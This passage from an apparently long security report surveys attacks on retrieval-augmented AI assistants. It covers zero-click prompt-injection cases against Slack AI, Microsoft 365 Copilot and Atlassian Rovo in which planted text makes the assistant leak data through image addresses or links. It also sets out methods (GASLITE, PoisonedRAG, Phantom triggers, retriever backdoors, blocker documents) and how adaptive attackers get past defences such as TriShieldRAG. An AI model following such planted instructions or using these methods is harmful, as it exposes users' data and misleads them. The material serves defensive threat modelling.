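The attacker therefore needed an account in the workspace, permission to post messages, and a victim who would ask the right question and then click the link. On August 19, five days after PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack called the evidence insufficient and pointed out that every member can search and view public channels, which it described as "intended behavior". Slack was right about who may read a public channel, but the attack relied on who may write to one and on Slack AI putting that text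 into the same prompt as a private message.

PromptArmor then disclosed the problem publicly, and Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch on August 20. Slack described the danger as someone with an existing account phishing users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Attackers may no longer have needed an account after August 14, when Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files too. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could now hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. It did not try this, having finished testing before the change.

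### EchoLeak: one e-mail from anyone

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their organisation's files, chats and e-mail. The attacker needed no account, and the victim did not have to click anything. Only employees can use Copilot, but it retrieves from their mailboxes, and anyone can send them e-mail.

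Ravia's team at Aim Labs sent a long e-mail with headings on several staff topics, such as leave of absence, and repeated its instructions under each heading. The team did not know how Copilot's retriever worked, but reasoned that a system that splits long e-mails into passages would match each passage to a different question. When an employee asked about one of the topics, Copilot retrieved the e-mail and followed the instructions. It wrote sensitive data from its prompt into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that data to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

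According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the patch was finished in May, the month before the findings became public. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia also found no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

The flaw has the public identifier CVE-2025-32711. The record in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists the attack as requiring no privileges and no user interaction. These ratings are reasonable under the usual scoring rules, but they leave out the access the attack depended on. The attacker had write access to part of the corpus, as did anyone with an e-mail address. An employee also had to ask Copilot something, but an innocent question about leave would be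 enough.

Arzanipour and colleagues' grid does not include the EchoLeak attacker. Even the weakest attacker in the grid can query the system and see its outputs, but the EchoLeak attacker could do neither. An employee asked the question, and a browser sent the attacker part of the answer. An operator who assumes that only staff can attack a staff-only assistant would leave this attacker out of the threat model.

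### Comparable cases from 2026

Strangers' e-mail could still reach Copilot after EchoLeak was fixed. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot without a click. The attacker again only had to send an e-mail, which the target never needed to open (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft patched all three between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

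The attacker had the same access as in EchoLeak, and only the ways to get data out had changed. Microsoft could remove the attacker's write access by excluding outside e-mail from retrieval, but the assistant would be much less useful if it couldn't find a client's message. As long as outside e-mail can be retrieved, any newly discovered way to get data out can make it dangerous again.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 5, 2026), the victim brings the malicious text into the system. An employee uploads a file from the internet that contains hidden instructions, then asks Rovo, an AI agent that works across Atlassian's products, to organise some tickets. Rovo opens a web address on the attacker's site with internal data attached, without asking for approval. Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent this, because the setting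 did not disable the tool for opening pages. PromptArmor says support tickets could also carry such instructions. It reported the flaw on May 23 and received an acknowledgement, but Rovo was still vulnerable when the account was published.

A separate flaw in Rovo required no write access to any document. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Varonis Threat Labs found a way to put instructions in a link that Rovo would carry out with a logged-in user's privileges after one click. Atlassian fixed the flaw on July 8. The attacker in this case uses the victim's query access, which an access matrix can easily omit if it lists only the queries that attackers submit under their own names.

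The help-desk assistant has no tools, so it cannot open a web page as Rovo did. But EchoLeak got its data out through an image that the employee's browser tried to load. If the help desk's chat window displays images from the assistant's answers, a stranger might be able to use a ticket to send parts of another customer's conversation to an outside server. "Read own answers" would then be the wrong entry for the anonymous customer. The company can test this by having the assistant's answer include a harmless image from a server the company controls and seeing whether the chat window loads it.

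## What the attacker knows and how much the attacker can spend

An attacker model also states the attacker's knowledge and budget, because two attackers with the same access can differ greatly in both. Suppose two customers can file help desk tickets. One writes a false refund number into a single ticket and hopes it turns up in answers. The other has downloaded the help desk's embedding model, tested fifty drafts against likely questions, and is willing to file a ticket every day for a month.

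### Four kinds of knowledge

An attacker can know something about the users' questions, the corpus, the models and the defence. The threat model should list knowledge of each separately, because an attacker who knows the embedding model perfectly may have no idea what users ask.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the questions users will ask. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) test attackers who know the exact questions, attackers who know the topic and have a sample of questions about it, and attackers who know almost nothing and want their text retrieved for all kinds of questions. The refund fraudster is probably at the middle level, since customers are sure to ask about refunds but nobody can predict their exact words. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that an attacker without a sample can generate one, and Xu and colleagues describe an attack called MIRAGE that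 simulates different personas to generate likely user questions.

An attacker who knows the corpus can work out what similarity score a planted passage has to beat, which was 0.80 in the password example. Without read access, the attacker can learn a little about the corpus by asking the assistant questions, or can aim for the highest similarity possible.

Knowledge of the models covers the embedding model, the generator and the settings around them, such as k and how the system splits documents. The labels "black-box" and "white-box" are often too vague to describe this knowledge. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) call for more precise threat models in machine-learning security and collect definitions that conflict. A black-box attacker has no substitute data to practise on in one paper, but has ready-trained models for the same task in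 another. An attacker who knows everything about a model except its training data is "white-box" in one paper and "gray-box" in another.

Knowledge of the defence includes which filters the operator runs and what triggers them. Anyone can learn this about a published defence, especially an open-source one, by reading its documentation.

### Public models and surrogates

Many retrievers use an embedding model that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that by February 2025, the small model MiniLM-L6 had more than 300 million downloads and appeared in more than 70,000 GitHub projects.

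With a downloaded copy, an attacker can score draft tickets unseen and also compute gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change a result, in this case the similarity between a passage and a question. GASLITE, the attack that Ben-Tov and Sharif built, uses gradients to write passages for questions the attacker has never seen. It starts by averaging the vectors of the sample questions Q:

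q* = (1/|Q|) · Σ E(q), summed over the questions q in Q.

If the retriever scores by multiplying and adding vector components, a passage's average score over the sample equals its score against the average question:

(1/|Q|) · Σ E(q)·E(p) = q*·E(p).

The attacker therefore needs to target only one vector, however many questions the sample contains. Each passage consists of the attacker's fixed message followed by 100 tokens of filler (a token is a word or a piece of one). The program uses gradients to find promising replacements for the filler tokens, measures each one's actual effect on the score, keeps the best and repeats this 100 times. The resulting filler usually reads as nonsense.

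In the password example, "How do I reset my password?" had the vector (0.8, 0.6). Suppose another customer writes "forgot my login", with the vector (0.936, 0.352). The average of the two vectors points in the direction (0.877, 0.481), and a passage with that vector scores 0.99 for both questions. The genuine instructions, d₁, score 0.96 and 0.84, so the planted passage ranks above them for both. It would also score highly for any wording whose vector falls between the two.

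Ben-Tov and Sharif tried their attack on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that uses MiniLM by default. They had already made ten passages hostile to Harry Potter, using questions from a public search dataset. They scattered these through the first novel, uploaded all seven, and asked 20 new questions about the character. OpenWebUI's own text splitting often joined a planted passage to a piece of the novel, but planted text still reached the top three results for 13 of the 20 questions, and 7 answers turned negative about Harry. Without the filler, the same hostile message reached the top three once and changed no answers.

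The attackers got this nearly white-box knowledge of the retriever from a default setting, but they didn't know how the application would split the text or which passages would compete with theirs.

If the company's model is private or unknown, an attacker can practise on a surrogate, a similar model that stands in for the real one. Tran and colleagues class this as grey-box access and warn that it is uncertain how well attacks developed with white-box access carry over to systems that outsiders can only query. The choice of model also matters to testers. Contriever, a retriever common in earlier research, was unusually easy to attack. A single GASLITE passage reached the top ten for every held-out question on a topic. A test on Contriever may therefore exaggerate the danger to a help desk that uses a different retriever.

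Knowing the exact question can partly make up for not knowing the model. When Ben-Tov and Sharif just copied the target question into the passage, it ranked in the top ten for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the retriever. When they used gradients to optimize the passage, it always ranked first on all nine retrievers.

### Budgets for passages, queries, computation and time

The passage budget is the number of passages an attacker can get into the index, counted after documents are split. A customer limited to five tickets may therefore have a budget of fifty passages if each ticket is long enough. The EchoLeak attack exploited this with a long e-mail.

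The query budget is the number of questions the attacker can ask the system. It can be zero, as it was in EchoLeak. The computation budget covers hardware and paid calls to language models. With its published settings, GASLITE tests roughly 256,000 candidate texts to produce one passage (100 rounds, 20 positions per round and 128 replacements per position). One graphics card should be enough for this, because most of the embedding models in the study have only about 110 million parameters.

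Time includes both the attacker's working hours and how long planted text stays in the index before somebody removes it. Researchers often leave time out. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

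### Five passages in a hundred thousand

Suppose the fraudster files five short tickets, each of which becomes one passage. Their share of the help desk's corpus is

5 / 100,000 = 0.005%.

But the retriever returns only five passages. If all five tickets score higher than the official refund page, their share of the retrieved text is

5 / 5 = 100%.

Adding 900,000 passages about other subjects would cut the first figure to 0.0005% without weakening the attack.

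Only the second figure affects the answer. Mohanty and colleagues measured its effect on their defence, TriShieldRAG, using sets of five passages, each containing a known number of false ones that had already passed the first filter.

| False passages among the five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer returned | 2% | 13% | 42% | 60% | 81% | 99% |

The attacker's share of the corpus is also a poor predictor of how often the attacker's passages are retrieved. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and planted ten passages promoting it among 8.8 million others. At least one appeared in the top ten results for 76% of new shopping questions. The roughly 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone or related words did about as well, at 75%. Ten plain copies of the same advertisement, without the text GASLITE adds, never appeared.

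The attacker's share of the corpus does affect the chance that a random inspection finds the false passages. If a member of staff reads 1,000 of the help desk's 100,000 passages, the chance of finding at least one of the five false tickets is about 5%. But a threat model that describes the attacker only as controlling "0.005% of the corpus" makes the attack sound negligible. It should state three numbers, each of which is five for this fraudster: the number of passages the attacker can add, the number of those that can compete for the same question, and k.

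### ToxicRAG and the meaning of "one passage per question"

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can add only one passage for each target question. The attacker knows the questions but nothing about the victim's models, not even which embedding model the system uses. Each passage presents the false answer as news. It gives the accepted answer, then describes invented events that made it out of date, and finally lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. A surrogate language model then answers the question using the passage. If it doesn't give the false answer, the attacker's program revises the passage, at most twice. This tests only whether the passage is persuasive, since the attacker can't test whether the victim's retriever will find it.

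An attacker who plants one passage per question still needs M passages for M questions. Lu and colleagues attacked 100 questions at a time and put all 100 planted passages in the same index. For Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries, that index held only 115 to 127 clean passages, so planted passages made up 44% to 47% of it. On average, more than two of the five passages retrieved for a question were planted, although the attacker had written only one for that question. The others, written for different questions, may not have supported the false answer, but they took places that clean evidence could have filled.

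At the help desk, an attacker who wanted to falsify the answers to 300 questions in this way would have to file 300 tickets, which somebody might notice. Some attacks use fewer passages than questions. GASLITE sorts its sample questions into groups and writes one passage for each group, and Xu and colleagues describe UniC-RAG, which also covers many questions with a small set of shared texts. A threat model should therefore give the total number of passages as well as the number per question.

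The table compares ToxicRAG's main experiment with GASLITE's main experiment, in which the attacker knows the topic. HotpotQA and MS MARCO are two other standard question sets.

| | ToxicRAG | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Known exactly | Topic known; half the questions as a sample, the other half for testing |
| Existing corpus | Not used | Not used |
| Retriever | Unknown | Full copy, with gradients |
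| Generator | Unknown; a surrogate stands in | Not tested |
| Planted passages | 1 per question, 100 in total | 10 per topic |
| Clean passages | Natural Questions: 115–127; HotpotQA: 200; MS MARCO: 9,139 | MS MARCO: 8.8 million |
| Victim models | 4 generators, 1 retriever | 9 retrievers |
| Success | The answer adopts the false claim | A planted passage reaches the top ten |
| Result | Natural Questions: 86–91%; HotpotQA: 74–80%; MS MARCO: 61–63% | Average above 50% on 6 of 9 retrievers |

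As with PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, the success rates of ToxicRAG and GASLITE don't show which attack is stronger. ToxicRAG was tested with far fewer clean passages, on questions the attacker already knew. GASLITE was tested with millions of other passages, on unseen questions, but it only needed to get its passages into the top ten, not change an answer.

GASLITE's results vary just as much with what the attacker knows. Its passage always ranks first when the attacker knows the question. When questions can be on any subject, at least one of 100 passages reaches the top ten only 5% to 20% of the time on most retrievers.

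ToxicRAG's figures are also less precise than they look. With the Llama-3-8B generator and the MiniLM retriever, Lu and colleagues report 88% success on Natural Questions in the main experiment and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers, with nominally the same settings. The program didn't always pick the same questions, which may explain the difference. But the 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack in any of the twelve main comparisons, where the lead ranged from 0 to 11 points. Lu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They also tested HotpotQA with up to 100,000 clean passages. ToxicRAG's success varied less with corpus size than one rival's did, so the tiny indexes probably don't fully explain its success.

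In both attacks, the attacker prepares the passages without querying the victim's system, so a limit on how many questions a customer can ask would not hinder either attack.

### Adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Research on classifiers shows why defences need to be tested against such attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got round seven of them. It found that some defences made standard gradient-based attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool.

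Mohanty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on their own defence, TriShieldRAG. Its first layer gives each new document a suspicion score and blocks it at 0.5 or above. A document that contains the target question word for word gets 0.5 for that alone. They used the PoisonedRAG attack, whose passages contain the question and scored exactly 0.500. The defence blocked nearly all of them and cut the attack's success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%.

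The adaptive attacker left out the question and gave each document an ordinary title. All 500 documents then passed the first layer, and the other two layers didn't help.

| Attack success | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original attack | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adaptive attack | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, original attack | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, adaptive attack | 86% | 85% |

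The last layer, which compares the answers of three language models, failed because all three received the same passages. When all five passages were false, the models' answers agreed almost perfectly and were wrong 99% of the time.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence gives no measurable protection against the adaptive attack and makes matters worse on Natural Questions. This is true if the same adaptive attack is used with and without the defence. But an attacker facing an undefended system would use the original attack, which succeeds 79% of the time on Natural Questions, while the best result against TriShieldRAG was 62%. The defence forced the attacker to give up the copied question, which seems to have been useful for retrieval. By this comparison, the defence lowered the attack's success rate by 17 points on Natural Questions and 4 on HotpotQA, which is very little for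 a defence that seemed to stop almost everything.

Even this result may be too generous to the defence, because the test labelled the planted documents as coming from an untrusted source and the second layer used that label. A false ticket at the help desk would have the same label as every other ticket. Mohanty and colleagues also did not test a white-box adaptive attacker, who could use gradients to make up for the missing question. The 62% therefore measures how well a very simple evasion works and gives an operator little information about the worst case.

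Ben-Tov and Sharif retested two published filters. The first rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it caught GASLITE's nonsense filler. When they adapted the attack, for instance by cutting the filler to ten tokens or making the search favour fluent text, it kept most of its success. The second filter rejects passages with unusually long vectors, which GASLITE tends to produce when the retriever's score depends on vector length. The version adapted to this filter reached the top ten for only 9.6% of questions, so an adaptive test can also show that a defence still helps.

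Many RAG defences have not been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. Mohanty and colleagues name two detectors, FilterRAG and RevPRAG, whose evaluations did not include an attacker adapting to the property they detect. The RAGuard paper reports that its defence resists strong adaptive attacks, partly by retrieving more passages so that false ones make up a smaller share. Mohanty and colleagues did not test RAGuard, but they point out that PoisonedRAG had earlier achieved 41% success even when 50 passages were retrieved, and that the two results still need reconciling. Lu and colleagues tested no defences against ToxicRAG.

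### The strongest attacker or a realistic one

Researchers disagree about how capable an attacker to assume. Ben-Tov and Sharif give their attacker a full copy of the retriever because they want to know the worst case. If a system withstands that attacker, it should also withstand someone with the same write access who knows less. Testing only with a weak attack can make a system look much safer than it is. Against the E5 retriever, an earlier gradient attack, which Ben-Tov and Sharif call Cor.Pois., got its passage into the top ten results for 35% of known questions, while copying the question into the passage worked for 59%.

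Strictly speaking, no attack experiment gives an upper bound, because someone may later invent a better attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif partly addressed this by calculating how well a passage would do if its vector perfectly matched the average question, without finding any text that had that vector. GASLITE achieved most of this result on every retriever. This is good evidence that there is little left to gain from this strategy, but a different one might do better.

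Apruzzese and colleagues argue for starting from what attackers really do. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so defenders should give priority to the likeliest attacks. A defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also examined phishing pages from among about 9,000 cases that had left a security company's detector uncertain in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a small number of the rest and found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

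This evidence would exclude a very successful gradient attack, because the detector would be confident that the phishing page was harmless, so the page would not be among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove the claim in their title, and that real attackers may compute gradients.

The argument also depends on the kind of system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues for assuming a realistic attacker in network intrusion detection, on the grounds that outsiders can't get the detector's gradients, the detector isn't built to take their queries, and network traffic must obey constraints that make it hard to alter freely. None of these reasons applies very well to the help desk, because its embedding model is public, it answers anyone's questions, and a ticket can say almost anything.

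*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues instead that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. Gradients make the search more efficient, so a test that uses them may still be informative about attackers who don't. This argument assumes that such attackers would work this way and doesn't show that any have.

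Cost is probably the most important point in the dispute, and it changes over time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that engineering a tool to produce varied attacks is expensive for criminals, but the optimisation itself is cheap. Ben-Tov and Sharif have published GASLITE's code, so an attacker no longer has to do all of that engineering. Still, the demonstrations against Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot needed only carefully worded messages, and ToxicRAG doesn't need gradients either. Gradients seem to help most when the attacker can't predict the question or when the planted text has a lot of competition, as the ten plain advertisements for the invented phone brand did.

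The help desk can be tested against both a realistic and a strong attacker, each with the same write access. The realistic attacker files five plainly worded tickets about refunds. The strong attacker also files five, but has tuned them on the public embedding model and knows every filter the company runs. It makes sense to test the realistic attacker first because this takes an afternoon, and if plain tickets get the false number into answers, the company can start fixing the problem before it rents a graphics card to tune the others. If the plain tickets fail, the company has learned only that the simplest attack doesn't work, and it still needs to test the strong attacker before it can claim that five tickets are not enough.

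## Attacks that change or block answers

An attacker who can file five tickets can use them to state a false refund number, tell the assistant to give one, or make the assistant refuse to answer. Someone who can reach the embedding model or other people's queries has more options. The table gives a full catalogue entry for each of the main families of attack on integrity and availability, except for the mechanism, which takes longer to explain. Persistence is how long an attack keeps working without further effort.

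| Family | Entry point | Preconditions | Success criterion | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning for a chosen answer | Any source the system indexes | Write access; a good guess at the question | The answer adopts the false claim | Until the passage leaves the index |
| Trigger-activated poisoning | Same | Write access; a word users will type; usually a copy of the retriever | The chosen behaviour appears with the trigger and not without it | Same, but dormant between triggers |
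| Slanting a topic | Same | Write access; sample questions on the topic | The average stance moves away from that of the clean system | Until the passage leaves the index |
| Query manipulation | The query, before retrieval | A way to alter other people's queries; a misleading passage in the corpus | The altered query retrieves that passage and the answer changes | One query, or as long as an altered template stays in use |
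| Retriever backdoor | The embedding model | Control of its training or its files | A trigger brings up the attacker's passages | Until the operator replaces the model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Any source the system indexes | Write access; a generator that follows planted instructions | The generator carries out the instruction | Until the passage leaves the index |
| Answer blocking | Same | Write access; a question the clean system answers | The system refuses that question | Same |
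| Memory poisoning | An agent's saved records | An agent that stores and reuses its interactions | A later answer or action changes | Across sessions, until someone deletes the record |

### The two conditions of corpus poisoning

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retriever must place it among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the generator must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question is likely to rank but contains no answer, while a persuasive false story may not resemble the question enough to rank.

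PoisonedRAG handles the conditions separately by joining two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I. The attacker writes I first, using a language model to draft about 30 words that support the false answer. The attacker then tests the draft by giving it to a model as the only context for the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker asks for another draft, up to 50 times, although one to three drafts were enough on average. The attacker then puts S in front of I to get the text retrieved. An attacker who doesn't know the retriever uses the question word for word as S, since no other text is likely to match it better. At the help desk, this would mean five tickets that all begin with "What number do I call about a refund?" and continue with five different stories about a new telephone line.

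With five such passages per question among 2.7 million genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of 100 questions from Natural Questions. The attacker could neither read the corpus nor query the system. The experiment used Google's PaLM 2 as the generator and counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. Human checkers found a 98% success rate for PaLM 2. For GPT-4 they found 92%, while the original counting method gave 97%. Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2, so the 97% for that model is best read as a historical result that nobody can reproduce exactly.

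Zou and colleagues also planted texts that met only one condition well. The table gives their results on Natural Questions.

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False story only | 48% | 69% |
| Instruction that quotes the question | 73% | 62% |
| Question and false story (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

The copied question matters less when the false story already resembles the question. On HotpotQA, the story without the copied question filled 99% of the retrieved places and succeeded every time. A filter that looks for copied questions would therefore miss some attacks that work without one.

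### PoisonedRAG in a later benchmark

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAG Security Bench, which tests 13 poisoning attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. GPT-4o-mini both generates and judges the answers, and the retriever selects five passages by cosine similarity. The team left out questions for which the clean system already gave the attacker's answer.

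Under these conditions, PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 62%. Planted passages again made up 96% of those retrieved, so the false stories must have been less persuasive. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them, often failed to produce a convincing one within the allowed number of tries. When GPT-4.1 wrote the stories instead, success rose to 84%, so the 62% partly reflects the use of a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attack on this dataset would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1.

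The team then added 5 or 30 correct passages to the corpus for each target question.

| Attack success on Natural Questions | Original corpus | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |

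In the original corpus, most questions retrieve only one correct passage, so planted text has little competition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant content is a simple and effective layer of defence. But they knew which questions the attacker had chosen, and they put the target question at the start of every added passage, the same technique PoisonedRAG uses. The help desk could do this for its refund number and a few dozen other sensitive facts, but not for questions it hasn't thought of.

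CorruptRAG held up best. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced it for an attacker who can plant only one passage per question. The passage repeats the question, then mentions both the correct answer and the false one. In the stronger version, a language model rewrites the part about the answers to read like ordinary background knowledge. However, the benchmark's retrieval scores suggest that it planted five passages per question, so the 88% doesn't measure what a single passage can do.

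Many of the attacks also worked on more elaborate systems, including some that retrieve several times before answering. One exception was FLARE, which drafts an answer first and retrieves only if the model gives the draft a low probability. This helps with general knowledge, but the help desk's assistant has to retrieve the company's refund number because no language model learned it in training. The attacks were also less effective in conversations over several turns, because the system rewrote each question using the earlier conversation and the rewritten question no longer matched the one in the planted passage.

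### Poison that waits for a trigger

PoisonedRAG needs new passages for every question. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) plants a single passage that is retrieved whenever a query contains a chosen word, such as a brand name, whatever else the user asks. For other queries, the passage stays out of the prompt, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

To write the part of the passage that attracts the retriever, the attacker collects unrelated queries q₁, …, qₙ and makes a second copy of each with the trigger t added. A program then changes the passage p word by word to reduce

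L = (1/n) · Σ [ sim(p, qⱼ) − sim(p, qⱼ + t) ].

The first term pushes the passage away from ordinary queries, and the second pulls it towards queries with the trigger. Just repeating the brand name many times didn't work. The passage also contains a command for the generator and, if safety training makes the generator resist the command, a string of tokens optimized with gradients to overcome that resistance. The main experiments therefore assume that the attacker has copies of both the retriever and the generator.

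The attack increased refusals by widely varying amounts. With the trigger "netflix", Llama-3-8B refused 12% of questions before the attack and 93% once the retriever had returned the planted passage. With "spotify", Gemma-7B went from 57% to 67%, so it was already refusing most of those questions before the attack. Hostile opinions about a brand or person are easier to attribute to the attack, because without it the models never produced the ones the attacker wanted, and with it they did so 80% to 96% of the time. These figures come from 25 questions per trigger, repeated three times. Chaudhari and colleagues also used one document to make NVIDIA's ChatRTX, a program that answers questions from a user's own files, produce hostile opinions about the Xbox, without knowing which retriever it used.

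In RAG Security Bench, Phantom's success rate on Natural Questions was 0% with cosine similarity and 97% with the dot product. The dot product multiplies and adds vector components without correcting for length, so a longer vector can score higher without pointing any closer to the query. In the password example, the passage about the office router had the vector (0, 1) and scored 0.60. Doubling its length to (0, 2) would raise its dot product to 1.20, enough to beat the genuine instructions, but leave its cosine score at 0.60. A threat model should therefore record the similarity function.

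Another trigger attack in the benchmark, AgentPoison, reached 99% with cosine similarity. However, its trigger is a program-optimised string, not a word the attacker expects people to use. Somebody has to get that string into the victim's query, which is much harder than waiting for a customer to mention Netflix.

### Slanting answers on a topic

An attacker who wants to shift opinion needs passages that suit many questions and don't look false. *Topic-FlipRAG* starts with a document that already takes the attacker's side. A language model lists the points that questions on the topic tend to raise, finds those the document neglects and adds them by changing words, rewriting sentences and inserting short pieces of text. Edit limits keep the text close to the original. The attacker then uses gradients from a public ranking model to generate a short string that raises the document's similarity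 to the whole set of questions.

*Topic-FlipRAG* also tested people and reports that their views on controversial topics shifted by more than 16% after they used the poisoned system. Filtering out improbable text, masking random words and reranking the passages all failed to stop the attack. The paper's threat model lets the attacker edit a few documents in the corpus. A help-desk customer can't do that, but could file an edited complaint as a new ticket.

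The attack also assumes that the system shows users which documents it retrieved. *FlippedRAG* asks many questions and uses the lists of retrieved documents to train a surrogate of the hidden retriever. The help desk shows only finished answers, so an attacker can't build a surrogate this way, but one who can download its embedding model doesn't need to. RAG Security Bench leaves out both attacks because their results depend heavily on the topic, so the benchmark's success rates don't show how well a defence protects against slanted answers.

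### Altered queries and backdoored retrievers

An attacker can also get the same misleading passage retrieved by changing the query. GGPP, one of the attacks that Xu and colleagues describe, adds optimised tokens to a known query so that the retriever returns false documents. The attacker has to alter the query before it reaches the retriever, for instance through a browser extension or a ready-made prompt that people copy. AIP hides a rare but natural phrase in such a prompt and plants documents that match the phrase.

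An attacker who alters the query can make the retriever return a misleading passage that was already in the corpus. At the help desk, the altered query could bring up the old wiki page with the 14-day return period. Every document in the corpus would be genuine, so a search for planted text would find nothing. The tester has to compare the query the user typed with the one the retriever received.

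A retriever backdoor, such as TrojanRAG's, alters the embedding model. BiasRAG poisons the query encoder so that a trigger steers retrieval towards prejudiced material about a demographic group. Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks often unrealistic against systems that use closed or widely trusted retrievers. Their view is reasonable for a popular public model, but less so for a copy that an outside contractor has fine-tuned.

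A backdoor in the embedding model remains after the company deletes the planted tickets. The trigger then has no planted tickets to retrieve, but one new ticket may restore the attack. Replacing the model is also laborious, because vectors from different models aren't comparable and the company would have to recompute all 100,000.

### False claims and injected instructions

Indirect prompt injection uses the same entry point as corpus poisoning, but the planted text contains instructions for the generator. Greshake and colleagues established this path in 2023, and the attacks on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot later used it. BIPIA is a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. According to Xu and colleagues, it covers five tasks, 250 attacker goals and 25 language models, and varies the instruction's position in the document. It also tests defences that mark the boundaries of outside text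 or remind the model not to follow instructions in it.

Published results conflict on whether false stories or instructions work better. In the PoisonedRAG experiments on Natural Questions, false stories succeeded 97% of the time and instructions 62%. In RAG Security Bench, false stories succeeded 62% of the time and instructions 94%. Retrieval explains part of the difference. PoisonedRAG quoted the question inside the instruction, and the planted texts took only 73% of the retrieved places. RAG Security Bench put a separate copy of the question before the instruction, and the planted texts took 91%. The generators also differed, so neither ranking is likely to hold for every system.

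*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes data poisoning and injected instructions as separate threats. In practice they overlap, since Phantom poisons the corpus with a passage that contains a command. The difference is clearer if we imagine a generator that treats retrieved text only as information, never as instructions. A ticket that states a false refund number would still work against it, but one that orders the assistant to give that number would not.

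The benchmark's results for InstructRAG fit this distinction. This defence prompts the generator to explain how its answer follows from the passages, and to use its own knowledge if they are unhelpful. It cut the success rate of planted instructions from 94% to 41%, but that of PoisonedRAG only from 62% to 57%.

A passage that imitates several retrieved documents is harder to classify. Suppose the company's code puts a numbered heading above each passage in the prompt. An attacker files one ticket containing similar headings, so the prompt appears to include a complaint, a wiki page and a staff notice that all give the false number. The ticket is corpus poisoning, because it contains no instructions and could mislead even a generator that never follows planted ones. But its apparent support comes from imitating headings that only the company's code should write, and removing such headings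 from retrieved text would leave a single false claim. A catalogue entry should record the forged structure as well as the claim, because an operator who only checks facts would miss this easier fix.

### Passages that cause refusals

An attacker can block an answer in at least three ways. The passage can contain an order to refuse, present material that makes a refusal seem appropriate, or set off the model's safety training, as in the trigger attack BadRAG. Blocker documents are the best-known attack of this kind, and RAG Security Bench tests three of their versions. On Natural Questions, a direct instruction blocked 85% of answers, and text that a language model had written to provoke refusals blocked 87%. The third version blocked only 59%, and it requires the attacker to see the system's response to each draft, because the attacker revises the passage repeatedly by comparing the real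 output with the wanted refusal.

Refusals were easier to prevent than false answers. None of the three versions blocked more than 5% of answers when five correct passages were added per question, or more than 7% when InstructRAG was used on the original corpus. This is probably because a refusal offers no competing answer, so the generator can still use one from another passage or one it learned in training. Training knowledge doesn't help with questions about a company's private facts.

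### Graphs, images and agent memory

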